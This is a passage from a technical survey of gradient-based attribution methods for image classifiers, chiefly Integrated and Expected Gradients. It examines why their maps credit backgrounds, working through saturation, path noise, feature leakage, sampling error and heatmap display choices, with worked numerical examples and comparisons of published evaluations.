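IG from a black baseline, $(0, 0)$, passes through the blends $(\alpha, 0.5\alpha)$. Their total evidence is $1.5\alpha$, which reaches the ceiling at $\alpha = 2/3$. Both slopes are 1 before that point and 0 after it, so both gradient terms are 2/3. The bird gets $1 \times 2/3 = 2/3$ of the credit and the greenery gets $0.5 \times 2/3 = 1/3$, even though deleting this background would not change the score.

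This isn't necessarily a mistake. The greenery adds 0.5 when there is no bird and nothing when there is one, and IG gives it a value between the two. Shapley values do something similar by averaging over the orders in which the two pieces of evidence could be added, which gives the greenery 1/4 and the bird 3/4. Deleting the greenery from the finished photograph measures only its effect when the bird is already there. Neither IG nor Shapley values measure that, although many people presumably read a map as if they did.

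EG's answer depends on what the baselines already contain. Suppose there are two equally likely baselines, one black and one with the same greenery as the photograph but no bird:

| Baseline $(o, b)$ | Credit for the bird | Credit for the greenery | Score of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| $(0, 0.5)$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average (EG) | 7/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 |

The credits in the bottom row add up to 3/4, as completeness requires. The greenery's share of the total has fallen from a third to two ninths.

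With the second baseline, the greenery gets zero attribution because the baseline matches the photograph there. Its attribution would also be zero if the score were $o + b$.

A baseline that already contains a bird, such as $(1, 0)$, gives zero credit to both the bird and the greenery, because the score stays at the ceiling along the whole path. In this example, the greenery gets credit only from baselines that contain no bird and less greenery than the input. Most ImageNet photographs are probably such baselines for a goldfinch photograph, so EG may not reduce this kind of credit by much.

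### Where along the path the credit builds up

In the example, the last third of the path contributes nothing because all the slopes there are zero. In a real network, the score can stay flat even where slopes are nonzero, as long as the contributions of all the pixels cancel. With many thousands of pixels, large positive and negative contributions can easily cancel.

Miglani and colleagues measured how much this matters. They split each path at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its rise and computed separate IG maps for the two parts. Completeness still holds for each part, so the attributions in the early map add up to 90% of the change in the logit and those in the late map to 10%. They did this for 2,500 ImageNet validation images, with a baseline of zeros and 200 steps:

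| Network | Average $\alpha$ at the split | Size of the late map relative to the early one | Similarity of the full map to the early map | Similarity of the full map to the late map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.7 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Size here means the Euclidean norm of the map (the square root of the sum of its squared attributions), and similarity means cosine similarity, which is 1 for two maps with the same pattern. For Inception-v3, the part of the path that accounts for a tenth of the change in the score produced a map two and a half times as large as the map from the rest of the path. In the example images, the late maps also looked noisier than the early ones, which were more focused on salient features.

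The early maps also ranked pixels better. Miglani and colleagues blacked out pixels in order of attribution, once starting with the highest and once with the lowest, and measured the gap between the two curves of the network's output. For Inception-v3, the gap was 0.28 with the early map, 0.16 with the late map and 0.25 with the full map. So the saturated stretch, which IG was supposed to make harmless, still dominates many IG maps. The slopes shrink after the score levels off, but they stay well above zero and add up over the long remaining part of the path. This doesn't fit the common description of saturation as slopes close to zero, which Sarpong and Commey repeat.

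These 2020 measurements are of IG, not EG. If the score followed the same curve along paths that start from training photographs, about 72% of EG's random draws for Inception-v3 would land on the flat stretch. But on a path that starts from a photograph of a fireboat, the fireboat has to fade first, so the goldfinch score may rise later. Miglani and colleagues list the effect of the baseline as an open question.

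Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues connected this noise to backgrounds in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021). They computed IG maps of a house finch and a flower pot from black baselines and found noisy attributions well outside both objects. They also found that the gradient was about an order of magnitude larger than the slope along the path, which determines how fast the score changes from blend to blend. In one image, the score hardly changed from $\alpha = 0.3$ onwards, yet the gradient stayed large.

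The paper "Guided Integrated Gradients" attributes the noisy gradients on blended images to the shape of the score around them. Images very close to a blend may have much higher or lower scores, which makes the gradient steep even if the path never visits those images. Gradients at different points of the path tended to resemble each other, so the noise accumulated instead of cancelling. The paper's method, Guided IG, bends the path to avoid steep gradients.

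EG is partly protected from this because it averages over many paths. Kapishnikov and colleagues accept that averaging over several straight paths can reduce the noise, as does *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023). However, all of EG's paths end at the same photograph. Near that end, the slope at pixel $i$ is roughly $g_i$ for every baseline, so averaging leaves $(x_i - \mu_i)\,g_i$, where $\mu_i$ is again the average baseline value at that pixel. If $g_i$ is noise, it survives wherever the photograph is brighter or darker than the training images usually are. Using more baselines reduces the noise from the fireboat end of the path, but can't remove this part.

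In *IDGI*, Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023) locate the noise within each step. They split a step into a move along the gradient, which changes the score, and a move at right angles to it, which doesn't. They call the second the noise direction. Suppose the slopes are 2 for a bird pixel and 1 for a sky pixel, and one step brightens the bird pixel by 0.1 and darkens the sky pixel by 0.2. The score changes by $2 \times 0.1 - 1 \times 0.2 = 0$, but IG assigns 0.2 to the bird pixel and −0.2 to the sky pixel. IDGI, their correction, divides the change in score among the pixels in proportion to their squared slopes, so both pixels get zero.

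The 0.2 and −0.2 may not be noise, because brightening the bird did help and darkening the sky did hurt. IDGI also loses linearity, the property that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. Since its formula no longer contains the difference between input and baseline, a patch of sky with large gradients can receive attribution even if it is the same in both.

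More recent work has not settled which part of the path causes the problem. According to *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, a straight path introduces fine texture as fast as large shapes, which can cause erratic gradients early in the path. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) also treats noise near the baseline as a problem and gives less weight to gradients there. Its calculation assumes that the noise at different points of the path is uncorrelated, which is hard to reconcile with the correlated gradients that Kapishnikov and colleagues found. Reducing the weight of the early part would also give relatively more weight to the late part, which Miglani and colleagues found noisier and less faithful.

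*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* traces the problem to the decision boundary, where the network switches from one class to another. In a small demonstration, the gradient peaked where the path crossed this boundary, and the paper concludes that summed gradients are meaningful only if the path does not cross it. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every baseline that EG draws from ImageNet, because nearly all of them belong to another class. The conclusion seems too strong, because the attributions are supposed to explain the rise in the score. The score has to rise somewhere between a fireboat and a goldfinch, and the gradient must be large where it rises quickly.

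Other researchers replace the straight line. *FRInGe* describes one method that follows the shortest path under a distance defined by the model's gradients. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) uses a generative model to learn a path, but does not prove that the path stays among realistic images. *Spectral Integrated Gradients* concedes that a path can be optimal by its own criterion without giving more faithful attributions. The most recent of these proposals, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keeps the user's chosen path and reweights the gradients along it, because imperceptible changes to an image can drastically alter an IG map without changing the prediction.

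Leaving out the path can also give better results. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compared a gradient-based map for language models with a version that integrates from a baseline of zeros, and the integrated version was slower and worse. The paper attributes the worse results to the part of the path where inputs are unlike the model's training data. Whether the same holds for photographs is unclear, since a darkened photograph is probably closer to an image classifier's training data than a shrunken word vector is to a language model's.

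### Credit for a place where the object could have been

Gradients can be misleading even on the original, unblended photograph, so noise along the path can't explain every background highlight. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces a dataset, BlockMNIST, that isolates one reason. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a patch of lines that looks the same in both classes and so carries no information about the class. Either block is equally likely to be on top.

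Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the uninformative block changed almost none of their predictions. So this block is a background that the networks don't need. Yet the input gradients (the slopes at the image itself) were large in both blocks, for both a convolutional network (ResNet18) and a simpler fully connected one.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. In other training images, the digit appears where this image has an empty patch, so the network has to be sensitive to digit-like strokes in both places. The slopes in the empty patch show how the output would change if someone began to draw a digit there. That is reasonable information for a slope to give, but on a map it makes the patch look as if it mattered.

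To test the explanation, networks were trained on a version of the images with the digit always on top. Their gradients then highlighted only the digit. These networks also relied on the digit's position: when it was at the bottom, their accuracy dropped to about 55%, hardly better than guessing. Birds can appear almost anywhere in ordinary photographs, so a network that can recognise them anywhere may well have gradients that also highlight the greenery around them.

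In adversarial training, a network learns from images slightly altered to mislead it. On the original BlockMNIST images, the gradients of networks trained this way highlighted the digit and suppressed the patch, unlike those of ordinary networks. This lends some support to Erion and colleagues' suggestion that highlighted backgrounds hint at a vulnerability to such alterations. But the ordinary networks' predictions didn't depend on the existing patch, so the vulnerability is to changes someone could make there.

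Shah and colleagues found related evidence in real photographs. They trained new networks on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, and others on images that kept only those with the smallest. For ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for predicting the label, as long as each image kept less than about 40% of its pixels. For adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful, as expected. This test can't show that leakage is the cause, and it assumes that a retrained network learns the same features as the original.

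Leakage also provably occurs in a simplified setting where each image is a row of $d$ blocks. One of the first $d/2$ blocks, chosen at random, contains the signal, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. All other blocks contain only weak noise. The theorem concerns a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer that separates the two classes by the largest possible margin. For every image, the gradient of this network's loss has the same size in each of the first $d/2$ blocks and is zero in the others. So the gradient shows which blocks can contain the signal, but not which one does in a given image. For adversarially trained networks, there is only a conjecture and a supporting experiment.

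The theorem is about plain gradients and doesn't automatically apply to IG or EG, which multiply gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline. The simplest case has two possible places for the signal and no noise. The training images are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ for one class and $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$ for the other. The classifier from the proof is linear with equal slopes on all blends of these images, so its score is $x_1 + x_2$ up to a constant factor. The image to explain is $(1, 0)$.

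- The gradient is $(1, 1)$, so the empty place looks as important as the signal.
- EG with all four training images as baselines gives $(1, 0)$. The average baseline is zero in both places, and the leak disappears.
- EG with baselines only from the other class gives $(1.5, 0.5)$. A quarter of the credit goes to the empty place, just as the corner without a seagull got credit in the previous section.

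So EG can remove the leak or bring it back, depending on the baselines. The second result also requires the empty place to be exactly average, which isn't true of the patch in a BlockMNIST image or of most greenery.

Shah and colleagues tested IG on BlockMNIST, along with four other attribution methods. On ordinary networks, IG highlighted the patch as well as the digit. It highlighted only the digit when the digit was always on top or the network was adversarially trained. They did not test EG, but it would probably highlight the patch too, since about half of its baselines would have a digit where the explained image has the patch.

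### When the map contradicts the local weights

Another argument applies to IG and EG because of how they are designed, whatever the training data. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. It divides the space of images into regions, and within each region it is a linear model with fixed weights and a fixed bias. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, propose that an attribution map should depend on the image only through the region it falls in, a property they call weak dependence. Plain gradients have this property because they equal the region's weights. IG does not, because it also uses gradients from other regions along its path.

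They illustrate the consequences with a function that Yang, Akhtar and colleagues also use in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023):

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 + 3x_2 & \text{if } x_1, x_2 \le 1 \\ 3x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_1, x_2 > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The points $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(4, 4)$ both lie in the second region, where $x_1$ has three times the weight of $x_2$. From a baseline of $(0, 0)$, IG gives the first point the attributions $(2.5, 3.5)$ and the second $(10, 6)$. Two thirds of the path to $(1.5, 1.5)$ lies in the region where $x_2$ has the larger weight, so $x_2$ gets the larger attribution. Only a quarter of the path to $(4, 4)$ lies there, so $x_1$ does. At $(2, 2)$, the two attributions are equal, at $(4, 4)$.

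If $x_1$ is the bird and $x_2$ the greenery, the map of the first image gives more attribution to the greenery, even though the score at that image is three times as sensitive to the bird. This happens because of the gradients at blends near the baseline.

The same reversal can occur without this function's sudden drop to zero when only one variable exceeds 1, which a ReLU network can't produce. The function $x_1 + 3x_2 + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ has no jump, and its weights at $(1.5, 1.5)$ are 5 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$. IG gives $x_1$ 3.5 and $x_2$ 4.5 there, so the variable with the smaller weight again gets more credit.

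Whether this is a defect depends on what the map is for. IG measures how the score built up from the baseline, and at $(1.5, 1.5)$ more of it came from $x_2$. The local weights measure how a small change to the input would affect the score at that point. Srinivas and Fleuret consider both notions of importance intuitive and prove that, in general, no single map can satisfy both.

The proof is a counting argument. With $D$ pixel values, a linear region has $D$ weights and one bias, so $D + 1$ numbers describe it, but a map has only $D$. If the map depends only on the region's weights and bias, two regions with different parameters must sometimes produce the same map. Srinivas and Fleuret define completeness broadly, as the requirement that the score can be recovered from the map and the image. That is impossible if two different linear functions share a map. With a baseline, the same argument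 applies to the difference between two scores. (The counting needs a mild assumption, for example that the map changes continuously with the parameters, since one could otherwise hide two numbers in one by interleaving their digits.) The result does not apply to networks without biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret propose giving the biases a share of the credit too.

The other solution is to choose a baseline in the same linear region as the image. The path then never leaves the region, so IG uses only the local weights. Srinivas and Fleuret mention this as a corner case, and Yang, Akhtar and colleagues build a method on it. Akhtar and Jalwana state as a formal proposition that path methods with such a baseline satisfy both completeness and weak dependence.

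This works less well than it sounds, because the difference term still multiplies the gradient. In the first function, the image $(4, 4)$ and the baseline $(3.9, 2)$ lie in the same region. IG gives $(0.3, 2)$, so $x_2$ gets most of the credit even though its weight is a third of $x_1$'s. The attributions reflect the weights only if all pixels differ from the baseline by the same amount. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues leave the difference term out of their proof.

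The more serious objection is that staying in the region brings saturation back. In the example with the ceiling, the photograph $(1, 0.5)$ lies in the flat region, where both weights are zero. From any baseline in that region, IG gives zero to both the greenery and the bird. Zero may be what we want for the greenery, but the baseline was supposed to keep the bird from getting zero. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that gradients at the image are often saturated for its most important features, and they hope that a large enough sample of neighbouring images will differ enough from the original. Their method, local path integration, uses training images with similar outputs as neighbours because the actual regions are hard to find. Many of these images probably lie in other regions, which may be why the method can work at all.

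Akhtar and Jalwana look for a baseline that differs from the image by at least a minimum amount at every pixel but has nearly the same logits. Completeness then means that the attributions sum to almost zero, although individual pixels can still get large positive or negative ones. If the baseline is also in the same linear region as the image, the path between them is almost perpendicular to the gradient. *IDGI* discards the part of a path perpendicular to the gradient as noise.

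## Sampling noise and display choices that make the background look important

The exact value of EG is an average over every baseline and every blend. Published maps show estimates of this value, computed from a limited number of random draws and then converted to colours. Either step can make the background look important even when its exact attribution is zero.

### How far off an average of 20 draws can be

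Each draw gives every pixel one product of slope and difference. The products vary between draws because the baseline image changes, for example from a fireboat to a trombone. If the products at a pixel have standard deviation $s$, their average over $k$ independent draws has a typical error of $s/\sqrt{k}$, so halving the error takes four times as many draws.

The number of draws varies between papers. Yang and colleagues gave EG 20 baselines, with one random path point each, when they tested local path integration. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* uses 50 baselines. Erion and colleagues used 100 samples for their example maps, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses 500. For the same network and photograph, the sampling error is five times as large with 20 draws as with 500.

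Yang and colleagues chose 20 so that every method would use about the same number of gradient computations. That is fair on cost, but EG has more to average over than IG. Suppose someone draws $n$ baselines and $m$ random points on the path from each. The variance of a pixel's estimate is then

$$\frac{B}{n} + \frac{P}{nm},$$

where $B$ is the variance of the pixel's IG attribution from baseline to baseline, and $P$ is the average variance of the products along a single path. For a fixed number of gradient computations $nm$, the sum is smallest with $m = 1$, which is why one random point per baseline makes sense. IG with a single baseline doesn't have the first term at all, and it can space its points evenly instead of leaving them to chance. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* accordingly reports that EG converges more slowly than IG with the same number of samples.

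Yang and colleagues found that EG scored better with more gradient computations. They attributed this to a better chance of drawing baselines similar to the input. But extra draws increase the number of similar baselines without increasing their share of the average, so lower sampling noise seems the better explanation.

All pixels in a draw share the same baseline and the same $\alpha$, so their errors can be correlated and form shapes instead of speckle. A single baseline image of a fireboat makes up 5% of the average with 20 draws, but only 0.2% with 500. With 20 draws, the outline of its hull may show up faintly among the leaves behind the goldfinch.

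### What the completeness check misses

Completeness holds exactly only when the integral is computed exactly, as *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes for the same estimator in forecasting. Comparing the sum of the attributions with the total that completeness requires can therefore show whether an estimate needs more draws. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests judging the gap between the two relative to the size of the output.

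The right total depends on the average baseline score. Averaging the scores of only the sampled baselines checks the path points but not whether those baselines represent the training set. Averaging over the whole training set checks both, but requires running the classifier once on every training image.

Even then, a small gap is weak evidence that the map is accurate. For a single draw, the sum over all pixels is

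$$\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} = \frac{d}{d\alpha}\, f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big),$$

which is the rate at which the score changes at that point of the path. The check therefore tests whether the average of this one number is right.

Pixel errors can cancel when the attributions are added up, so their total absolute size can be far larger than the gap between the sum and its correct value. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 pixels. If, for simplicity, their errors are independent, normal and equally large, the sum of the absolute errors is about 180 times the typical size of the signed sum, which is the gap. If the attributions should add up to 11 logits and the typical gap is 0.11, or 1%, which most people would be happy with, the map still contains about 20 logits of absolute error.

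### From attributions to a picture

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* draws its maps by summing each pixel's attributions over the colour channels, taking the absolute value and capping the result at the 99th percentile. The colour scale runs from zero to that cap. Sampling noise on a lawn or a sky tends to be a large area of small values with mixed signs, and each of these steps affects how that area looks.

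Adding up the channels before taking the absolute value lets some of the noise cancel. A green pixel with attributions of 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 for red, green and blue gets a sum of zero, but it would get 0.6 if the absolute values were taken first. If the channel errors are independent and equally large, the sum is only $\sqrt{3}$ times as noisy as one channel, while three contributions of the same size and sign add up to three times one of them. Real effects can also cancel, so a pixel whose red raises the score and whose blue lowers it by the same amount also ends up at zero.

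The sampling errors on a lawn are positive at some pixels and negative at others, so they average out to roughly zero over a large enough patch. Taking absolute values removes the signs, so every error counts as importance and the lawn looks evenly bright in the heatmap.

The cap keeps a few extreme pixels from making everything else look black. Suppose the largest attribution is 1, the 99th percentile is 0.1 and a typical background pixel has 0.01. Capping at the 99th percentile raises the background from 1% to 10% of full brightness, and makes the strongest pixel look no more important than one with a tenth of its attribution. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* caps at the 99.9th percentile, which affects about 262 pixels in its 512 by 512 images. It also applies the cap before computing its scores, so the cap can change the measured outside share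 as well as the picture. The outside share goes up if the strongest pixels lie on the object.

Rescaling gives every map the full range of brightness, even if one photograph's attributions are a hundred times smaller than another's. It can also mislead when the values are signed. *A matter of attitude* (2023) points out that scaling raw gradients from most negative to most positive and showing them as a single image makes a gradient of zero appear at medium intensity. A background with zero gradients then looks moderately important. The paper proposes separate maps for positive and negative gradients.

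### An illustration with made-up numbers

To see how much of a map can be noise, suppose that background pixels cover 80% of the image and have a true attribution of 0. Object pixels cover the other 20% and have a true attribution of $0.2s$. Each single-draw estimate has normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$ at every pixel.

After $k$ draws, the estimate at a background pixel is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma = s/\sqrt{k}$. Its average absolute value is

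$$\sigma \times 2\int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80\,\sigma.$$

At an object pixel the estimate has mean $\mu = 0.2s$, and the same kind of integral gives

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-\mu^2/(2\sigma^2)} + \mu\left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) - 1\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

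With 20 draws, $\sigma$ is about $0.224s$. The average absolute value is $0.178s$ in the background and $0.245s$ on the object. Weighting by area gives $0.8 \times 0.178s = 0.143s$ for the background and $0.2 \times 0.245s = 0.049s$ for the object, so the background holds about 74% of the displayed importance.

| Draws | Average magnitude, background | Average magnitude, object | Background's share of the map |
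|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.357$s$ | 0.392$s$ | 78% |
| 20 | 0.178$s$ | 0.245$s$ | 74% |
| 50 | 0.113$s$ | 0.210$s$ | 68% |
| 100 | 0.080$s$ | 0.202$s$ | 61% |
| 500 | 0.036$s$ | 0.200$s$ | 42% |
| 10,000 | 0.008$s$ | 0.200$s$ | 14% |

As $k$ grows, the background's magnitude shrinks towards zero and the object's settles at $0.2s$, so the background's share of the total magnitude slowly falls towards zero. With 20 draws, that share is still not far from the 80% that pure noise would give, which is the same as the background's share of the area.

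The background looks less dominant than these shares suggest because its importance is spread over four times the area. With 20 draws and a cap at the 99th percentile, the average background pixel is at 29% of full brightness and the average object pixel is at 39%, so the map would look like a grey haze with a slightly lighter patch. With 500 draws and the same cap, the figures are 13% and 73%, and the bird would be clearly visible.

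The numbers depend heavily on the invented ratio of 0.2 between the object's attribution and $s$. If the two were equal, 20 draws would do as well as 500 do here. In a real network, $s$ also differs between pixels. It is presumably larger where the slopes are steep or the photograph is unusually bright or dark, so some backgrounds will be noisier than others.

### Should the signs stay?

*Re-calibrating Feature Attributions for Model Interpretation* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) mainly criticizes the use of absolute values. Raw attributions often switch between positive and negative from one pixel to the next, even in fairly uniform regions, so researchers take absolute values to get a sensible picture. This changes how the pixels rank. If the bird has an attribution of 3, the leaves 1 and the sky −4, the bird ranks first and the sky last, but by absolute value the sky ranks first.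 The three attributions add up to zero, as completeness would require for a photograph with an average score, but their absolute values add up to 8. The axioms hold for the signed attributions, so they don't justify a map of absolute values.

The paper's remedy, re-calibration, decides for each pixel separately which path points to use. The reasoning is that a good reference for a pixel should lie in the direction that lowers the score. If the slope is positive, the reference should be darker than the input at that pixel, and if the slope is negative, it should be brighter. So the method

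1. computes the slope at a path point,
2. takes the difference between the input and the blended image at that pixel, which has the same sign as the difference from the baseline,
3. keeps the product if the two have the same sign and discards it if not,
4. averages the products it kept and multiplies by a constant.

A version that needs less computation first averages the gradients along each path, then keeps or discards the whole baseline. Since neighbouring pixels can keep different points, the method no longer follows one straight line for the whole image.

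Yang and colleagues tested re-calibration on EG and four other methods, with 50 gradient computations each on ImageNet. EG used 50 baselines and one random point per baseline. Re-calibration improved all five methods in tests that remove or insert pixels in order of attribution, with a "reasonably large" gain for EG. It also generally helped when networks were retrained on the altered CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. In another test, it generally raised the correlation between the attributions in random groups of pixels and the change in output when those pixels are set to zero. Next to an example for the network VGG-16, the paper lists EG scores of 6.6 with signed values, 7.0 with absolute values and 13.4 after re-calibration. According to the caption, lower scores are better, which would make re-calibration the worst of the three, so the caption is probably wrong.

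Despite these scores, re-calibration has two serious drawbacks for anyone worried about backgrounds. First, it removes all negative evidence. In the earlier example of a black bird on a black sky, EG with an average brightness of 0.5 gave the bird 2 and the sky −0.5. For the sky, slope and difference never have the same sign, so re-calibration gives it zero. The map then adds up to 2 instead of 1.5 and doesn't show that the sky lowered the score. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may violate completeness.

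The other drawback is that noise no longer averages out. In the illustration above, half of a background pixel's draws are positive and half are negative. Averaging only the positive ones gives $0.80s$, compared with $0.88s$ for an object pixel. The background would therefore account for about 78% of the map, and more draws would not change this. The scores improved, so real networks evidently behave better than the illustration. Still, a re-calibrated map can't show that a background's positive and negative contributions balance.

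There is also a case for showing magnitudes. A sky with an attribution of −4 affects the score more than a bird with 3, and someone who wants to know which regions the classifier responds to should see it. Yang and colleagues' tests give some support to this, because the existing methods relied heavily on absolute values to do well. If all pixels had equally large normal errors, as in the illustration, signed values would always separate object from background better. The size of an attribution therefore seems to carry information about where the object is, even when its sign is unreliable.

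Smilkov and colleagues give a different reason. They found that absolute values made clearer pictures on ImageNet, and they suggest that the sign of a gradient depends on context. For example, a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient, while a white ball on a dark background has a positive one. On MNIST the digits are always white, so positive gradients indicate evidence for the class. This argument is weaker for EG, which multiplies the gradient by the difference between the input and a baseline. A dark ball is darker than most baselines, so this difference is usually negative, and multiplying it by a negative gradient gives a positive attribution, just as for the white ball.

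Taking absolute values makes evidence for the class look the same as evidence against it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) leaves absolute gradients out of its comparison for this reason. A map with one colour for each sign and a neutral shade at zero keeps both the sign and the size. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows maps both ways and computes rank correlations with and without absolute values, which seems better than choosing one.

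### Checks a user can run

The simplest check is to raise $k$. With four times as many draws, sampling noise should fall by about half, while a real attribution should remain. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), a paper on a different way of estimating Shapley values, forecasts how many samples a result will need by estimating the current variance from several independent runs and relying on the variance falling in proportion to $1/n$. The same method works for EG. If the error after 50 draws is three times what the user can accept, about 450 draws should be enough. The user can estimate this error from the spread of the individual draws, without computing any extra gradients.

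A threshold of two standard errors is too lenient for single pixels. In a photograph with 40,000 background pixels whose true attribution is zero, about 2,000 would exceed it by chance.

Repeating the whole calculation with new baselines and new path points shows which highlights are stable. In the illustration, two independent signed maps correlate at only about 0.11 when each uses 20 draws, but at 0.76 when each uses 500. If a patch of greenery is highlighted in one map and not in the other, the highlight is probably noise. A highlight that appears every time is part of the exact EG value, though it may still come from the baselines, odd blends or the path noise that Kapishnikov and colleagues describe.

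It also helps to show the signed map next to the magnitude map, with the same colour scale for all repeats. If the background looks bright in the magnitude map but finely mixes both colours in the signed map, more draws are the first thing to try.

Sums over a region are usually more reliable than single-pixel attributions. The user outlines the object and adds up the signed attributions inside and outside the outline, before any capping. In the illustration with 50,000 pixels and 20 draws, independent errors would leave the background's signed sum at about 2% of the object's, even though the background holds 74% of the total magnitude. Real errors are not independent, so the user should compute the background's sum separately for each of the $k$ draws and divide the standard deviation of these sums by $\sqrt{k}$. This standard error accounts for errors that pixels share, such as those from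 the fireboat's hull. The user should also total positive and negative attributions separately, because a background with +10 in the leaves and −10 in the sky sums to zero even though both regions matter to the score.

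## What comparisons of attribution maps have found

A highlight that passes these checks is part of the exact EG value, but the checks don't show whether EG puts more credit on backgrounds than other methods do. To find out, researchers compare maps made with different baselines or methods for the same classifier and photographs. Nobody knows what the correct map of a deep network looks like, so they judge the maps indirectly. Some remove the highest-ranked pixels and measure how far the class score falls, and others measure how much of the attribution lies on the labelled object.

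### Removing the highest-ranked pixels

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels and colleagues computed attribution maps for 1,000 images that Inception V4 classifies correctly, using each of their baselines in turn. They replaced a growing share of each map's top-ranked pixels, either with the image's mean colour or with pixels from a blurred copy of the image, and tracked the logit of the correct class. A faster drop in the logit indicated a better ranking. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline matched them when the replacement pixels were also blurred.

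Another test removed a growing square around the map's centre of mass. All the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random noise. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest that this is because the object is usually near the middle of the picture, and so is the centre of mass of a noise map. The test would also miss the problem with backgrounds, because a map that highlights a ring of greenery around a bird and leaves the bird dark still has its centre of mass on the bird.

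Yang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison to test local path integration (LPI), their variant of EG. LPI takes its baselines from training images that the network treats much like the input:

1. Run the training images through the network and record their logits.
2. Group the images into a few clusters with similar logits (nine for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34).
3. Split each cluster again, and keep the image nearest the centre of each small group as its representative.
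4. Find the cluster that the input belongs to, and draw baselines from its representatives, with larger groups counting for more.

The remaining steps are the same as in EG. With 1,000 classes and fewer than ten clusters, the average cluster holds more than a hundred classes' worth of images, so the clusters are "local" only in a loose sense. A goldfinch photograph would probably share its cluster with photographs of many other birds, perhaps with branches and sky in the background.

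The test covered all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In the insertion game, pixels go into an empty image in order of attribution, and a good map makes the score rise early. In the deletion game, pixels leave the photograph in the same order, and a good map makes the score fall early. Each result is the area under the curve of the score, as a fraction of the original score:

| Method | VGG-16, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | ResNet-34, insertion | ResNet-34, deletion |
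|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPI | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.547 | 0.257 |
| Adversarial gradient integration | 0.484 | 0.184 | 0.531 | 0.278 |
| EG | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.526 | 0.259 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.425 | 0.222 | 0.489 | 0.425 |
| Input gradients | 0.418 | 0.204 | 0.487 | 0.175 |
| Random order | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.356 |

Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. EG beat IG on all four scores, and IG did worse than a random order at deletion on ResNet-34. LPI beat EG on all four, but only by 0.005 and 0.002 on deletion. Yang and colleagues chose the numbers of clusters empirically, so tuning might partly explain leads this small.

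Plain input gradients, which use no baseline, have the best deletion score on ResNet-34, at 0.175. This conflicts with the paper's statement that LPI outperformed every other method in all the results, so the score may be a misprint. If it is correct, the simplest method in the table beat all the path methods at this task.

Yang and colleagues also propose combining the two games in a measure called DiffID. For each fraction $\delta$, it takes the score of an image missing its lowest-ranked pixels and subtracts the score of one missing its highest-ranked pixels. Since both images are damaged, the subtraction is meant to partly cancel the effect of the damage itself. (The paper's definition has both games remove the lowest-ranked pixels, which must be a slip, because the two images would then be identical and DiffID would always be zero.) The area under DiffID's curve should equal the insertion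 score minus the deletion score if both games fill the gaps in the same way. On ResNet-34, this subtraction gives 0.064 for IG, 0.267 for EG, 0.290 for LPI and 0.312 for input gradients.

### Where the claim about EG and backgrounds comes from

In the same paper, Yang and colleagues state that EG often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. Their evidence is a handful of example maps, in which LPI marks the object more cleanly than EG. They don't measure how much attribution falls outside the objects or test whether the backgrounds in the examples are irrelevant to the network.

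The insertion and deletion scores can't show whether a map highlights the object or the background because they don't depend on where the object is. If a network relied on greenery, a map would need to highlight greenery to score well.

Sampling noise could also explain part of what the examples show, since each EG map averages only 20 draws. LPI used 20 draws as well, but its baselines come from a single cluster and so probably vary less, which would make its maps less noisy. LPI with 5 draws did better than EG with 20 on ResNet-34, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Comparing the LPI map with an EG map averaged over several hundred draws would have helped to test it.

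### The choice of replacement pixels

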